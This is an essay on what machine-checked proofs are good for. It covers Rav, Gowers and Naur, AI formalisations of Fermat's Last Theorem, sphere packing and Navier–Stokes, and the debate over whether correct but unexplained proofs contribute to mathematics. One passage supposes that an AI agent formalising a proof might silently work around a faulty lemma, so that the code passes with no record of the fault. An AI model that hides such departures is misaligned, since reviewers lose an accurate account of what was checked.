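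In the 1840s Ernst Kummer studied how unique factorisation fails in the number systems used to attack Fermat's Last Theorem. He proved the theorem for every exponent that is a "regular" prime, which means roughly that the failure does not block the proof. All the odd primes below 37 are regular.

Sometimes a theory helps in a different field. In music, going up a pure fifth multiplies a note's frequency by 3/2, and going up an octave doubles it. If a number *a* of pure fifths made exactly *b* octaves, 3^*a* would equal 2^(*a*+*b*), which unique factorisation rules out. Twelve pure fifths overshoot seven octaves by about 1.4%, so piano tuners have to make the fifths slightly narrower than pure.

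### Rav's oracle

In *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* (1999), the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined a computer called Pythiagora that instantly gives the right answer to any mathematical question. He thought it would put an end to mathematics, because people would stop having new ideas.

Rav argued that mathematicians invent methods and concepts while they search for proofs. One of his examples is Goldbach's conjecture about sums of two primes. While trying to prove it, mathematicians developed sieve methods, which estimate how many numbers remain after removing the multiples of small primes. They have used these methods on many other problems. Rav thought the methods mattered more than whether the conjecture is true. If mathematicians in 1900 had been able to ask Pythiagora whether the conjecture was true, they might never have developed sieve methods.

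One reply is that most number theorists already believe Goldbach's conjecture, so a "yes" from the oracle would not surprise them much. They keep working on it because they want to know why it is true, and they could still want to know that after the oracle answered. Hundreds of mathematicians came to a lecture on the Riemann proof in December 2026 even though they already knew the answer.

The oracle's answers could also help people build theories. Somebody who asked it which of √1, √2, √3 and so on are whole numbers or fractions would soon notice that only the roots of perfect squares are. They could then ask whether the pattern holds in other number systems, find that it fails for the Gaussian integers whose imaginary part is even, and start looking for what property that system lacks.

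They could even get proofs from it. For example, they could use yes-or-no questions to identify each symbol in the shortest formal proof of Goldbach's conjecture, one after another. Seven questions are enough to identify one symbol out of 128, so a proof of 30,000 symbols would take 210,000 questions. The proof might be as hard to understand as the Riemann archive, but people could study it.

These replies show that an oracle wouldn't have to end mathematics, though Rav may still be right that many people would lose the motivation to go on. The replies also depend on someone choosing good questions. In the 1970s John McKay noticed that 196,883 + 1 = 196,884. The sum is easy to check, and an oracle would only confirm that it is correct. McKay saw that one number came from the Monster, the largest sporadic group, and the other from modular forms, a subject with no known connection to it. Mathematicians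 guessed that the two were linked, and Richard Borcherds won a Fields Medal in 1998 for proving it.

### Problem solvers and theory builders

Some mathematicians would be happier with Rav's oracle than others. In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000), Timothy Gowers contrasted people who solve problems to understand mathematics better with people who want to understand mathematics so they can solve problems. Most mathematicians do both but differ in which they care about more. Gowers gave Michael Atiyah as an example of a theory builder and Paul Erdős as one of a problem solver.

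Gowers defended combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, against the complaint that it is a collection of unrelated problems. He argued that general principles connect the problems, even though nobody can state most of them precisely as theorems. One of his examples is an argument that Erdős published in 1947.

The probabilistic method can show that a party of 100 guests could have no ten who all know each other and no ten who are all strangers. If a coin toss decides whether each pair of guests know each other, any group of ten depends on 45 tosses. The chance that all 45 land the same way is 1 in 2⁴⁴, or about 1 in 17.59 trillion. There are about 17.31 trillion groups of ten, so the average number of groups per party who are all acquainted or all strangers is about 0.98. Because this average is below 1, at least one possible party must have no such group.

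Few people need to know the result about 100 party guests. The valuable part is the method of proving that something exists by choosing at random and working out an average, which mathematicians now use throughout combinatorics. A theory can therefore consist largely of methods, and someone who kept only the checked statement about the guests would lose this one.

Theory builders have sometimes undervalued this kind of mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *In Math, Rigor Is Vital* describes the influence of Bourbaki, a secret group of mathematicians founded in France in the 1930s that rewrote mathematics in a very abstract style. Combinatorics and the study of networks suited that style badly, and many leading universities neglected them for decades. The article reports that Lean and its library also suit number theory and algebraic geometry better than the study of networks. If mathematicians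 judged theories by how well they fit into such a library, they might again undervalue fields that don't suit it.

### Naur's two teams

Programmers have a similar problem with code that works but that nobody understands. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' minds, which they can't fully write down, and that the program's text is a by-product.

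Naur took his idea of a theory from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building"* (Dave, 2025) quotes Ryle's comparison of a theory to a farmer's path. The farmer has to dig and carry gravel to make the path, but afterwards anyone can stroll along it. Ryle thought it was wrong to assume that Euclid discovered his geometry in the order in which the *Elements* presents it.

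In Naur's main example, group A had written a compiler and group B wanted to extend it. Group B had the full text and thorough documentation, and could ask group A for advice. As codepoetics recounts in *Holding A Theory*, several of group B's main proposals still ignored features the compiler already had and added patches that would have ruined its design. Group A saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives.

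Naur listed three things that programmers can do if they have the theory of a program. He didn't apply them to formal proofs, but a Lean proof is also a program, and the last column of this table extends his tests to one:

| Test | For a program | For a formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | How does each part relate to the task in the world that it handles? | Which piece of mathematics does each definition or lemma express? |
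| Justify | Why is each part the way it is? | Why does the proof take this route, and why does a lemma need its assumptions? |
| Modify | How can the existing design meet a new demand? | How can somebody generalise the theorem, or replace one part, without starting again? |

Naur thought that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if it still runs, but this seems too strong. *Holding A Theory* objects that code and documentation carry part of the theory, and that programmers could get much better at passing it on. Mathematics supports the objection, since people can still learn geometry from Euclid without being able to ask him questions, though they usually have teachers as well.

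### Mathlib and the Fermat proof

Mathlib does fairly well on these tests, mainly because of the people who maintain it. According to Quanta Magazine, it has more than 120,000 definitions and 260,000 theorems, and a group of mathematicians vets new contributions. They can explain what a definition is for and why they chose it over the alternatives. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich compares using the library to building a spaceship from off-the-shelf parts instead of having to mine the iron first.

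Modifying Mathlib is harder because changing a definition can break proofs that rely on it. The maintainers therefore have to pick one version of each concept, even where several are reasonable. But fitting a proof to shared definitions can improve the mathematics. The team that checked Scholze's theorem in Lean also found a cleaner proof and refined some of his ideas.

Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is over five times as long as Mathlib, and Claude wrote it in eleven days in August 2026. The excerpts from Claude's reasoning in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* provide some evidence about Naur's tests.

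On the sixth day, after a human reviewer's remark, Claude reread the statements in a finished part of the proof to work out which of Barry Mazur's arguments it had used. It concluded that it had followed one from 1977, not the 1978 argument that it thought people usually cite. An author who already had the theory of the proof wouldn't have needed to reread it, but Claude could at least recover an explanation from what it had written.

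A day later it worked out why one statement assumed that a certain prime p was not 2. Roughly, the argument provides the sums u + v and u² + v² for certain pairs of numbers, and needs the product uv. Since

uv = ((u + v)² − (u² + v²)) / 2,

it has to divide by 2. In arithmetic modulo 2, that means dividing by 0. This is a good answer to a "justify" question. It is hard to say how typical it is, though, because Claude chose most of the excerpts and Anthropic had not independently verified the mathematics in them.

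Claude needed written documentation to keep track of its own project. Anthropic reports that in earlier attempts the agents lost track of their progress and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to the Prove2Me platform, which keeps a map of all the statements and describes each one in ordinary language. The agents seem to have passed some of the theory to one another through this documentation, as Naur's critic would expect.

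The Fermat proof does worst on the test of modification. Claude proved the deep theorems it needed, including results by Mazur and Kenneth Ribet, only in the special cases the argument uses. A number theorist who needs Ribet's theorem for another purpose may find, like someone who has only the proof for √2, that the checked version doesn't apply. Anthropic says most of the code is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept.

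By contrast, Claude benefited from other people's reusable work. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), the proof's main argument covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards. For smaller primes, the proof can rely on Kummer's result about regular primes, which four mathematicians had already formalised.

Buzzard, who writes Xena, warmly praised the achievement but said that mathematically it "tells us essentially nothing". He had already been 99.9% sure of the theorem, and the code follows the early literature. He is continuing his own formalisation, which has a five-year grant of about £1 million and follows a more modern proof. He has promised to add basic objects of number theory to Mathlib and to write a document that lets people explore the argument.

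In October, Avigad, Buzzard and five other experts went further, writing in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that the Fermat code "probably has little ongoing value". This seems to conflict with Buzzard's comment to Anthropic that such code is now "robust enough to be built upon". But the code can be robust enough for Claude to build on its own earlier lemmas, as it did for eleven days, without being useful to anyone else. Its size is also a practical obstacle, since compiling it takes nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib.

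### The sphere-packing code

The clearest test of modification came from another project. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved how densely equal spheres can fill eight-dimensional space. A group of Lean users was formalising her proof when, in February 2026, the company Math, Inc. used AI to complete the formalisation before they did.

The group tried to make the company's code reusable. According to Avigad and colleagues, the group found that cleaning it up was more trouble than it was worth, so they threw it away and wrote their own, with plenty of help from AI. Like group B's patches, the company's code did what it was written to do but was a poor basis for further work. The group's own use of AI suggests that the problem wasn't simply that AI had written the code. This is only the judgement of experts who sympathise with the original project, and nobody has published a comparison of how long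 cleaning up and rewriting would have taken.

Kontorovich calls the work missing from a collection of checked theorems "canonization". David Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes him describing the product of this work as "general, reusable, coherent, efficient, and compatible with the rest". Canonization often involves changing the definitions and sometimes the theorem itself. In *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*, an August talk at the Tata Institute, Hariharan (2026) used the sphere-packing project to illustrate the difference between verifying a result and canonizing it.

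Mathematicians who only want to know whether their own results are correct don't need canonised code. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, is written for them. Ugly code that passes the check is good enough, and they can delete it afterwards.

People who want a formal library of all mathematics disagree about how much this matters. Asher (2026), in *Formalize everything, now!*, argues that AI can already formalise mathematics on a large scale, so people should start building the library. Avigad and colleagues want such a library too, but say that a bad formalisation of known results is worse than none. The sphere-packing group could throw the bad code away, so the greater danger is that people who would have written a good version give up because somebody has already claimed the theorem.

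One alternative is to begin with the concepts. *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (Alonso, 2026) lists the Annals Challenge among current projects. Its aim is to state the theorems from a leading journal, the *Annals of Mathematics*, in Lean without proving them. This requires defining everything the theorems are about, and later provers can use those definitions.

### Who gets the credit for a definition?

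Bessis, who left mathematical research to found a machine-learning company, thinks mathematicians reward the wrong thing. He describes an unwritten code in which "definitions are worth zero points" and the best jobs go to people who proved the hardest theorems.

His evidence comes partly from his own career. He considers Theorem 0.5 in an unpublished paper one of his best results, yet calls it "shockingly easy to prove". The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state. He then used one of those definitions to solve a well-known problem in his field. The solution made his reputation, not the definitions, and he jokes that the David who solved the problem is a "social parasite" on the David who wrote the definitions.

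According to Bessis, the system worked well enough while hard theorems required new concepts, because a proof of a famous conjecture showed that its author had found some. A proof made with AI may not show this. He imagined a company producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis a year later, though he didn't expect exactly that to happen. The real proof came sooner and was more than eight times as long.

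Bessis's own story can also support the old system, since he got credit for his definition indirectly, by solving a problem with it. Peter Scholze, whom Bessis quotes, cares more about definitions than about anything else in mathematics, but says that people can't find the right ones by pure thought and need problems to see which concept is missing. Rewarding solutions may therefore be a reasonable way to encourage good concepts, at least when people have to find the solutions themselves.

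Definitions are also much harder to judge than proofs. Bessis admits that rewarding theorems protects mathematics from favouritism, because a proof by an unknown student counts as much as one by a professor's friend. He suggests a scale of mathematical intelligence that would credit concepts, but accepts that the scores would be subjective, which might reasonably worry a hiring committee.

He may also be generalising too much from his own field. Once he had the right definitions, the proofs followed easily, but the four-colour theorem needs only simple concepts and is still very hard to prove. Gowers describes combinatorics as a field where much of the creativity goes into the argument.

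Bessis's practical worry that nobody would be rewarded for cleaning up after Math, Inc. has so far proved only partly right. He quotes the mathematician Patrick Massot's warning that AI companies would turn the area into "a giant radioactive wasteland", but the sphere-packing group carried on, and so did Buzzard, whose grant pays for more than a checked theorem. In *The Wandering Must Continue*, Park (2026) proposes similar funding for others, through posts at mathematical institutes for understanding and simplifying machine-made proofs. The holders would have to produce explanations instead of new theorems.

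### Can AI build a theory?

Park doubts that AI can build theories without people. He accepts that language models are excellent at searching for proofs once somebody has fixed the axioms and the target, but says they can't identify on their own which kind of mathematics a new subject needs. He gives no evidence for this limit, and the models have changed so quickly that any such claim is risky.

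AI solutions to the first batch of First Proof problems gave some evidence early in 2026 that models can prove results without building theory. Bessis quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who noticed that human authors often invent useful objects and terms as they work, "while the models usually just plow ahead". Bessis rated the best models' ability to canonise a proof at barely above zero, though he expected that to change.

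In November, the company Axiom released a library that is more like a theory than a proof. *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes the library, which was written by AI and runs to some 16 million lines. It is based on a reference work of about 7,500 pages on the foundations of algebraic geometry. Axiom says that people and AI systems can import the library's definitions and theorems into their own proofs. If that works in practice, AI can now produce much of what the Fermat and sphere-packing code lacked.

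But humans developed most of the theory in the library. Johan de Jong started the Stacks Project in 2005, and hundreds of mathematicians have since improved it. They had already chosen the concepts, stated every assumption and given each result a permanent label. Translating this work into Lean still requires many decisions about definitions, but that is a different task from deciding which concepts to define. The claim that the library is reusable also comes from Axiom itself. The best evidence for it would be outsiders using the library in proofs that Axiom had not planned.

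AI has also produced results that other mathematicians built on. Avigad and colleagues single out OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture and an August result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) explains that the August result raised the proportion of zeros proven to obey the Riemann hypothesis. In the experts' view, both results contributed to people's understanding, but mathematicians had already posed both problems.

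The chain of theta lifts in the Riemann proof may be the best candidate for a concept of Claude's own. Claude suggested it only to bound a sum over primes. Sieve methods also began as a way to attack particular problems about primes, and became part of a theory when people found that they worked on other problems. If number theorists can use similar chains to bound sums unrelated to ζ, it will be hard to deny that an AI contributed a concept to mathematics.

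## What is a checked theorem good for before anyone can explain it?

Number theorists can already use the theorem that Claude proved with a chain of theta lifts, although nobody can yet explain why such a chain should bound a sum over primes. Many published results assume the Riemann hypothesis or a related hypothesis. Those results hold if the hypothesis is true, whether or not anyone understands why it is.

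### Proving that a number is prime

The Miller–Rabin test, with its randomly chosen numbers, grew out of a test that Gary Miller published in 1976, which involves no randomness.

To test whether an odd number n is prime, we choose a smaller positive number a, called a base, and write n − 1 as an odd number d times a power of 2. We find the remainder when a^d is divided by n, then square repeatedly, taking the remainder each time, until the exponent reaches n − 1. If n is prime, the last remainder in this list must be 1, and the only remainders whose squares leave remainder 1 are 1 and n − 1. The list must therefore start with 1 or contain n − 1. If it does neither, n isn't prime.

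For n = 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, n − 1 is 560, or 35 × 16. Dividing 2^35, 2^70, 2^140, 2^280 and 2^560 by 561 leaves the remainders 263, 166, 67, 1 and 1. The list neither starts with 1 nor contains 560, so 561 isn't prime.

Every odd composite number has a base that shows it isn't prime, but the difficulty is knowing when to stop looking for one. In *Explicit Bounds for Primality Testing and Related Problems* (1990), Eric Bach showed that if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, the smallest such base is below 2(ln n)², where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 30-digit number near 10³⁰, ln n is about 69.08, so the limit is about 9,500. Trying only the primes up to that limit is enough, and there are fewer than 1,200 of them, so a laptop can finish in under a second.

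The proof uses the hypothesis to bound sums of Dirichlet characters, the repeating patterns of values that define Dirichlet L-functions. One such character is 1 at primes like 5 and 13, which leave a remainder of 1 on division by 4, and −1 at primes like 3 and 7, which leave 3. For every odd composite n, some character equals 1 at every base that fails to show that n is composite. If all the small bases failed, this character would equal 1 at all the small primes, and the sum of its values there would be the number of those primes. But the hypothesis implies that the values nearly cancel once the primes go much beyond (ln n)², so some base below Bach's limit must show that n is composite.

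Until November 2026, passing the test with every base up to Bach's limit proved a number prime only on the assumption that the hypothesis was true. That assumption is no longer needed. Sutherland notes that "GRH" in the Riemann release covers only Dirichlet L-functions, which is all that Bach's limit requires. Anyone who had formalised Bach's argument in Lean with the hypothesis as an extra axiom could replace that axiom with the imported theorem.

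The checked theorem justifies Miller's simple test, but the practical gain is small because people could already use a more complicated test instead. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found that test in 2002. It is reasonably fast for large numbers and has never depended on an unproved hypothesis. With the best known methods, doubling the number of digits multiplies the work by about 64 for their test and about 16 for Miller's. For numbers below about 3.3 × 10²⁴, Jonathan Sorenson and Jonathan Webster had already shown by computer that the first 13 primes are enough.

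### Where the premise runs out

Other results need the hypothesis for functions that the release doesn't cover. The decimal expansion of 1/7, 0.142857…, repeats every six digits. For any prime p other than 2 and 5, the repeating block of 1/p has at most p − 1 digits. It has the full length for 7, 17, 19, 23 and 29, but 1/11 is 0.0909…, which repeats every two digits. Emil Artin's 1927 conjecture implies that infinitely many primes have blocks of full length.

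Christopher Hooley proved Artin's conjecture in 1967, assuming the Riemann hypothesis holds for certain Dedekind zeta functions. His argument also gives the proportion of primes with full-length blocks, about 37%. But the theorem of November 2026 doesn't make Hooley's result unconditional.

Some Dedekind zeta functions are covered indirectly. The one for the Gaussian integers is a product:

ζ(s) × (1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …)

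The second factor is a Dirichlet L-function. A product is 0 only where one of its factors is 0, so the Riemann hypothesis for the Gaussian integers follows, and nobody needs to understand the proof to see this. The same argument works for the number system built from √10. Hooley also needs systems built from the cube root of 10, the fifth root and so on. Their zeta functions contain factors that are not Dirichlet L-functions, which the checked theorem doesn't cover.

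Mathematicians sometimes write "assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis" for either the narrower or the wider version, so anyone removing the assumption from an old paper must find out which one the author meant. Extending the theorem to other functions takes some understanding of the proof, because Lean can show which steps fail for a different function but not whether another argument could replace them. An AI system might still prove the wider hypothesis without anyone understanding the first proof. Number theorists could then use that hypothesis as a premise too, though it would also have limits.

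### Settling a doubt about fluids

In September 2026 a Lean check settled whether a proof was correct when its written version had left experts struggling. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p = νΔu + f and ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point and time, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity, or internal friction, and f is an outside force, such as a propeller. The second equation says that the fluid can't be compressed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof of any one of these four statements:

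| Statement | Space | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unlimited | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth for ever |
| B | Periodic: the flow repeats in every direction | None | The same |
| C | Unlimited | Smooth | For some starting flow and some force, no smooth flow lasts for ever |
| D | Periodic | Smooth | The same |

OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves C and D. For every positive viscosity, it constructs a force under which the speed of a fluid initially at rest grows without limit as time approaches 1, while the fluid's total kinetic energy stays bounded. The force is smooth, with no jumps, spikes or sudden bends, and acts only within a limited region and period.

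The problem is hard because the force must be smooth. If any force were allowed, somebody could invent a flow whose speed becomes infinite and then calculate the force that produces it, but that force would normally become infinite too. OpenAI's flow is a vortex that tightens into an ever thinner column. When the remaining time falls to a hundredth, the column's radius falls to a tenth and the speeds rise roughly tenfold. The column's energy still falls to roughly a tenth, because its volume shrinks about a thousandfold. By itself, this vortex would need an infinite force in a ring around the column. Small oscillating pulses in the ring carry momentum that cancels the infinite part, leaving a smooth force.

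C and A can both be true, because fluids might lose smoothness only when something pushes them. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026), which reuses part of the construction, says that OpenAI's result does not address the unforced statements. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls the route to the prize through C a "controversial loophole".

The paper is 166 pages long, and the number theorist James Maynard told NPR (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026) that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who uses AI in his own research, complained that the proof doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. But NPR found that few mathematicians thought it was wrong, because OpenAI had published a Lean proof with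 it. Avigad and colleagues, who call the written proof "mostly incomprehensible", say that the signal that it was correct played a key role in this case. Such a signal had not played a key role for Fermat's Last Theorem, which nobody seriously doubted.

A machine check establishes only the formal statement. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, which describes the Lean code, reports formal theorems that suitable starting flows and forces exist for C and D. In the paper, the fluid also starts at rest, but the description doesn't mention this. Readers who need this detail should look for it in the code rather than assume that the headline theorem includes it. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* contains separate Lean versions of C and D, which readers can compare with OpenAI's.

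The theorem is useful even to people who never learn how the vortex works. Any proof of statement A that would work just as well with a smooth force must contain a mistake, because the conclusion is false with a force. Researchers trying to prove A therefore know they must use the absence of a force somewhere. The theorem has no immediate use in engineering, though. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that real fluids consist of molecules, whereas the equations treat a fluid as continuous at every scale.

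In November Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a blow-up with no outside force, which would make A false. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they start from an approximate solution found by computer, prove that an exact one exists nearby, and provide a Lean formalisation. But a check settles a doubt only for people who can see everything the check depends on. Faisal (2026) reported a day later, in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, that the key numerical calculation had not been released.

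### Finding mistakes in print

Formalising a proof can also be useful when nobody doubts the theorem, because it can reveal mistakes in the published proof. In 2023 Tao was formalising one of his own papers, on an inequality related to Maclaurin's, when he had to prove in Lean that a certain number was positive. In one small case the number was 0, and the published proof divided by it. He repaired the proof by handling the small cases separately. Finding the mistake took no new insight into the inequality, because the statement he had to prove in Lean was false.

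Mistakes could go unnoticed much more easily in the classification of finite simple groups, whose published proof fills about 15,000 pages by many authors. In 1983 Daniel Gorenstein announced that the proof was complete, but one large case still had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed in 2004 with about 1,200 more pages. When Axiom's AI agents formalised the whole proof in 24 days in 2026, they found further errors in the published arguments. Axiom says in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that most were minor.

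An error that is minor for the classification may still matter to group theorists who cite individual lemmas from those 15,000 pages. A lemma that fails in one overlooked case could invalidate an argument that depends on that case. For these readers, a list of the errors may be more useful than another confirmation of the main theorem.

The kernel doesn't produce a list of errors in the published text. It rejects a step if the formal proof is wrong, but the mistake may have been made by the person or AI system that translated the proof, not by the original author. And if an AI agent works around a faulty lemma without saying so, the finished code will pass without any sign of the fault. People learn about the errors only if somebody compares the code with the published text, or if the agents record where they had to depart from it.

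Mathematicians can look for mistakes in the same way before they publish. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes having AI formalise the parts of a long paper as "checkpoints". In his field, the study of equations like Navier–Stokes, a typical paper of more than 100 pages has five or six largely separate parts, all of which have to work. If each of six parts had a 5% chance of containing a fatal error (an illustrative figure), the whole paper would have a 26% chance of failing. Taylor says checking the parts lets him and his colleagues take bigger risks. He understands his own arguments, so he doesn't need the formal proof to explain them. He says about ten hours of Lean classes were enough for him to confirm that AI had formalised his papers correctly.

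### Programs that must not fail

Formal proofs that can be produced quickly may be most valuable outside mathematics. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that formalising OpenAI's 166 pages by hand would have taken 132,800 hours. He starts from a rule of thumb that a page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours, and assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company's AI took 17 hours. The comparison is rough, since 17 hours is elapsed time and not total effort, but the saving is clearly very large. Cook suggests using such proofs to confirm that a set of security policies is consistent, or that a contract written as a program can't cost its owner more than a stated amount.

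The owner of such a contract wants the guarantee, not a theory of contracts. The same is often true of security. The Heartbleed bug, which became public in 2014, affected a widely used program for encrypting web traffic. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim that it was up to 64 kilobytes long, and ask for it back. The server returned that many bytes from its memory, which could include passwords. A proof that a program never reads beyond the end of a message rules this out. Few people would learn anything from reading such a proof, which is likely to be long and dull because it has to show, for each place where the program reads from memory, that some earlier line checked the length.

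In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries in a joint project with a company called Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property false. Such work used to be very slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, though that proof covers everything the core is supposed to do, while Claude's proofs cover particular properties.

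What these proofs guarantee depends on the exact statement. One shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error, but it covers only programs that run as a single thread, with input up to a set size. A program without memory errors can still do the wrong thing, such as send a payment to the wrong account. Users of the libraries therefore need to understand what was proved and whether it covers their case, even if nobody reads the proofs.

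### Turning a correct proof into a readable one

People in pure mathematics usually want an explanation, and an unexplained proof can be the starting point for one. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result on 8 September. That month Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University began to publish what they called a "readable and accessible version" in two parts. In the first part, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), they claim no original mathematical contribution, though they add a simpler model to explain the core of the vortex. That part alone has about 180 pages, more than OpenAI's whole paper.

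Lei and Ren's *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026) followed on 27 November. It gives a shorter complete proof, with a main text of fewer than 120 pages. Lei and Ren build their vortex from finitely many pieces with no error left over, whereas OpenAI used an infinite series of ever smaller corrections that left a tiny error. They also drop several stages of the original construction and identify two of OpenAI's ideas that they kept, which partly answers Gómez-Serrano's complaint.

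They also prove a new result, that a smooth starting flow can blow up under a force as small as anyone likes, though not zero. They restart the flow just before it blows up and magnify it, which works because the force fades extremely fast near the point where the fluid blows up. Someone who knew only that C is true would have had no reason to expect this result.

Computer scientists reworked another AI proof in October. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to 0, as −5, 1 and 4 do. A simple method sorts the list and, for each number, searches the rest from both ends at once, which takes about n² steps for n numbers. Computer scientists had long assumed that no method could bring the exponent below 2. They had also assumed that no method could bring it below 3 for finding the shortest route between every pair of n places in a network.

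An internal Anthropic model found a proof that both assumptions are false. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), which lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the lower 3SUM exponent would save about 1% of the steps even if the new method had no extra overhead.

Many papers argue that if 3SUM has no faster method, then neither does some other problem, such as deciding whether any three of n points lie on a line. The result shows that this premise is false, so the arguments, though still valid, are no longer evidence that the other problems are hard. They don't show that those problems are easy either. Researchers can make this correction before they understand the new method, just as they can use Bach's limit without understanding the Riemann proof.

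Other mathematicians also built on OpenAI's unit-distance result, which concerns how many pairs of n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid, each point away from the edges has four others at distance 1, which makes about 2n pairs. It has twelve others at distance 5, because 25 equals both 3² + 4² and 5² + 0², so shrinking the grid until this distance becomes 1 gives about 6n pairs. Larger grids contain distances shared by even more pairs, but the number of pairs still grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, but OpenAI's model showed that some arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number.

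These proofs were easier to absorb than the Riemann archive, partly because each was short enough for a few specialists to study as a whole. Mathematicians published an explanation alongside the unit-distance proof, and even OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper begins with a physical description of the vortex and an outline of the argument. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, like Lei and Ren, already knew their subjects well enough to replace the parts they found clumsy. The Lean proof may also have helped Lei and Ren, who could spend months on OpenAI's argument with little fear that it was wrong.

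It also helps if a person can explain the ideas. In September, Tao (2026) wrote that Buckmaster had told him the key ideas of a related proof over the phone. Roughly, the slow, large-scale motion of the fluid amplifies small, rapid ripples until they take over, and then the process repeats on a smaller scale. AI had contributed a good deal to the proof, but Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent weeks reworking it.

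On 20 November Tao ranked three new results by how well "digested" they were. The most digested was a blow-up for fluids without viscosity, which had a proof people could read. The unforced Navier–Stokes proof came second, since its strategy was clear but the paper still needed work. The Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, came last. Tao expected that digesting it would take some time, but thought it would help that Alpöge was available to answer questions.

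AI can do some of the explaining too. *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026) used Claude to pick out the key elements of an earlier human proof about fluids in porous material. The researchers simplified the proof, partly with their own ideas, and only then had AI formalise it.

Lei and Ren's simplified proof appeared 80 days after OpenAI's announcement. On 5 December the Riemann archive had been public for 15.

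## Is a correct proof by itself a contribution to mathematics?

If nobody ever explains the Riemann archive, number theorists will still have a theorem they can rely on. Whether the archive would count as a contribution to mathematics depends on what people want proofs for. If a proof only has to be correct, the archive is better than most journal articles, because several programs have checked every step. It has contributed much less so far if a proof should also teach people something.

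### The Standard View

The first answer fits well with the Standard View, on which an informal proof is correct only if somebody could turn it into a formal one. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) compares several versions of this view and argues against all of them.

The strictest version comes from the philosopher Yacin Hamami, who holds that a proof is rigorous if and only if people can routinely translate it into a formal proof. Jody Azzouni's version is looser. He thinks an informal proof indicates a formal one by convincing other mathematicians that it exists, but need not contain instructions for writing it. For Avigad, judging that an argument is correct amounts to judging that a formal proof exists, whatever the reader has in mind at the time. He expects whoever writes the formal proof to fill gaps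 and correct errors.

Formalising the picture of odd numbers as L-shaped borders requires replacing the grid with pairs of numbers, a step the drawing does not indicate. Hamami could accept the picture only if that replacement counts as routine. Azzouni could accept it because it convinces people that a formal proof exists, and Avigad could accept it because somebody with enough patience could write one.

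Azzouni uses his version to explain why mathematicians agree so closely on which proofs are correct. Historians can argue about the causes of a war for centuries, but a dispute about a proof usually ends with one side admitting a mistake. If a formal proof exists, a sceptic who keeps asking for reasons eventually runs out of steps to question, whoever is arguing. The view also explains why small slips do little harm, since an argument with a misplaced sign is usually close to a correct formal proof.

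Fenner Tanswell has objected to the view that an informal proof indicates a formal one, because an informal proof can usually be turned into many formal proofs, in different systems, and so can't indicate any one in particular. Avigad counts this in the view's favour. If there are many ways to formalise a proof, a reader who thinks a formal version exists is less likely to be wrong.

The history of proof is harder to reconcile with this view. Readers of Euclid agreed about his proofs for over two thousand years before Gottlob Frege published the first modern formal system in 1879. Weatherall and Wolfson explain that logicians designed formal systems to fit the arguments mathematicians already accepted. They see logic as a theory of mathematical practice, much as Newton's is a theory of planetary motion. When astronomers found that Mercury's orbit didn't quite follow Newton's theory, they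 tried to explain the discrepancy rather than call the orbit incorrect. Likewise, Weatherall and Wolfson expect that if mathematicians accepted a proof that no known system could express, logicians would be excited and look for a new system.

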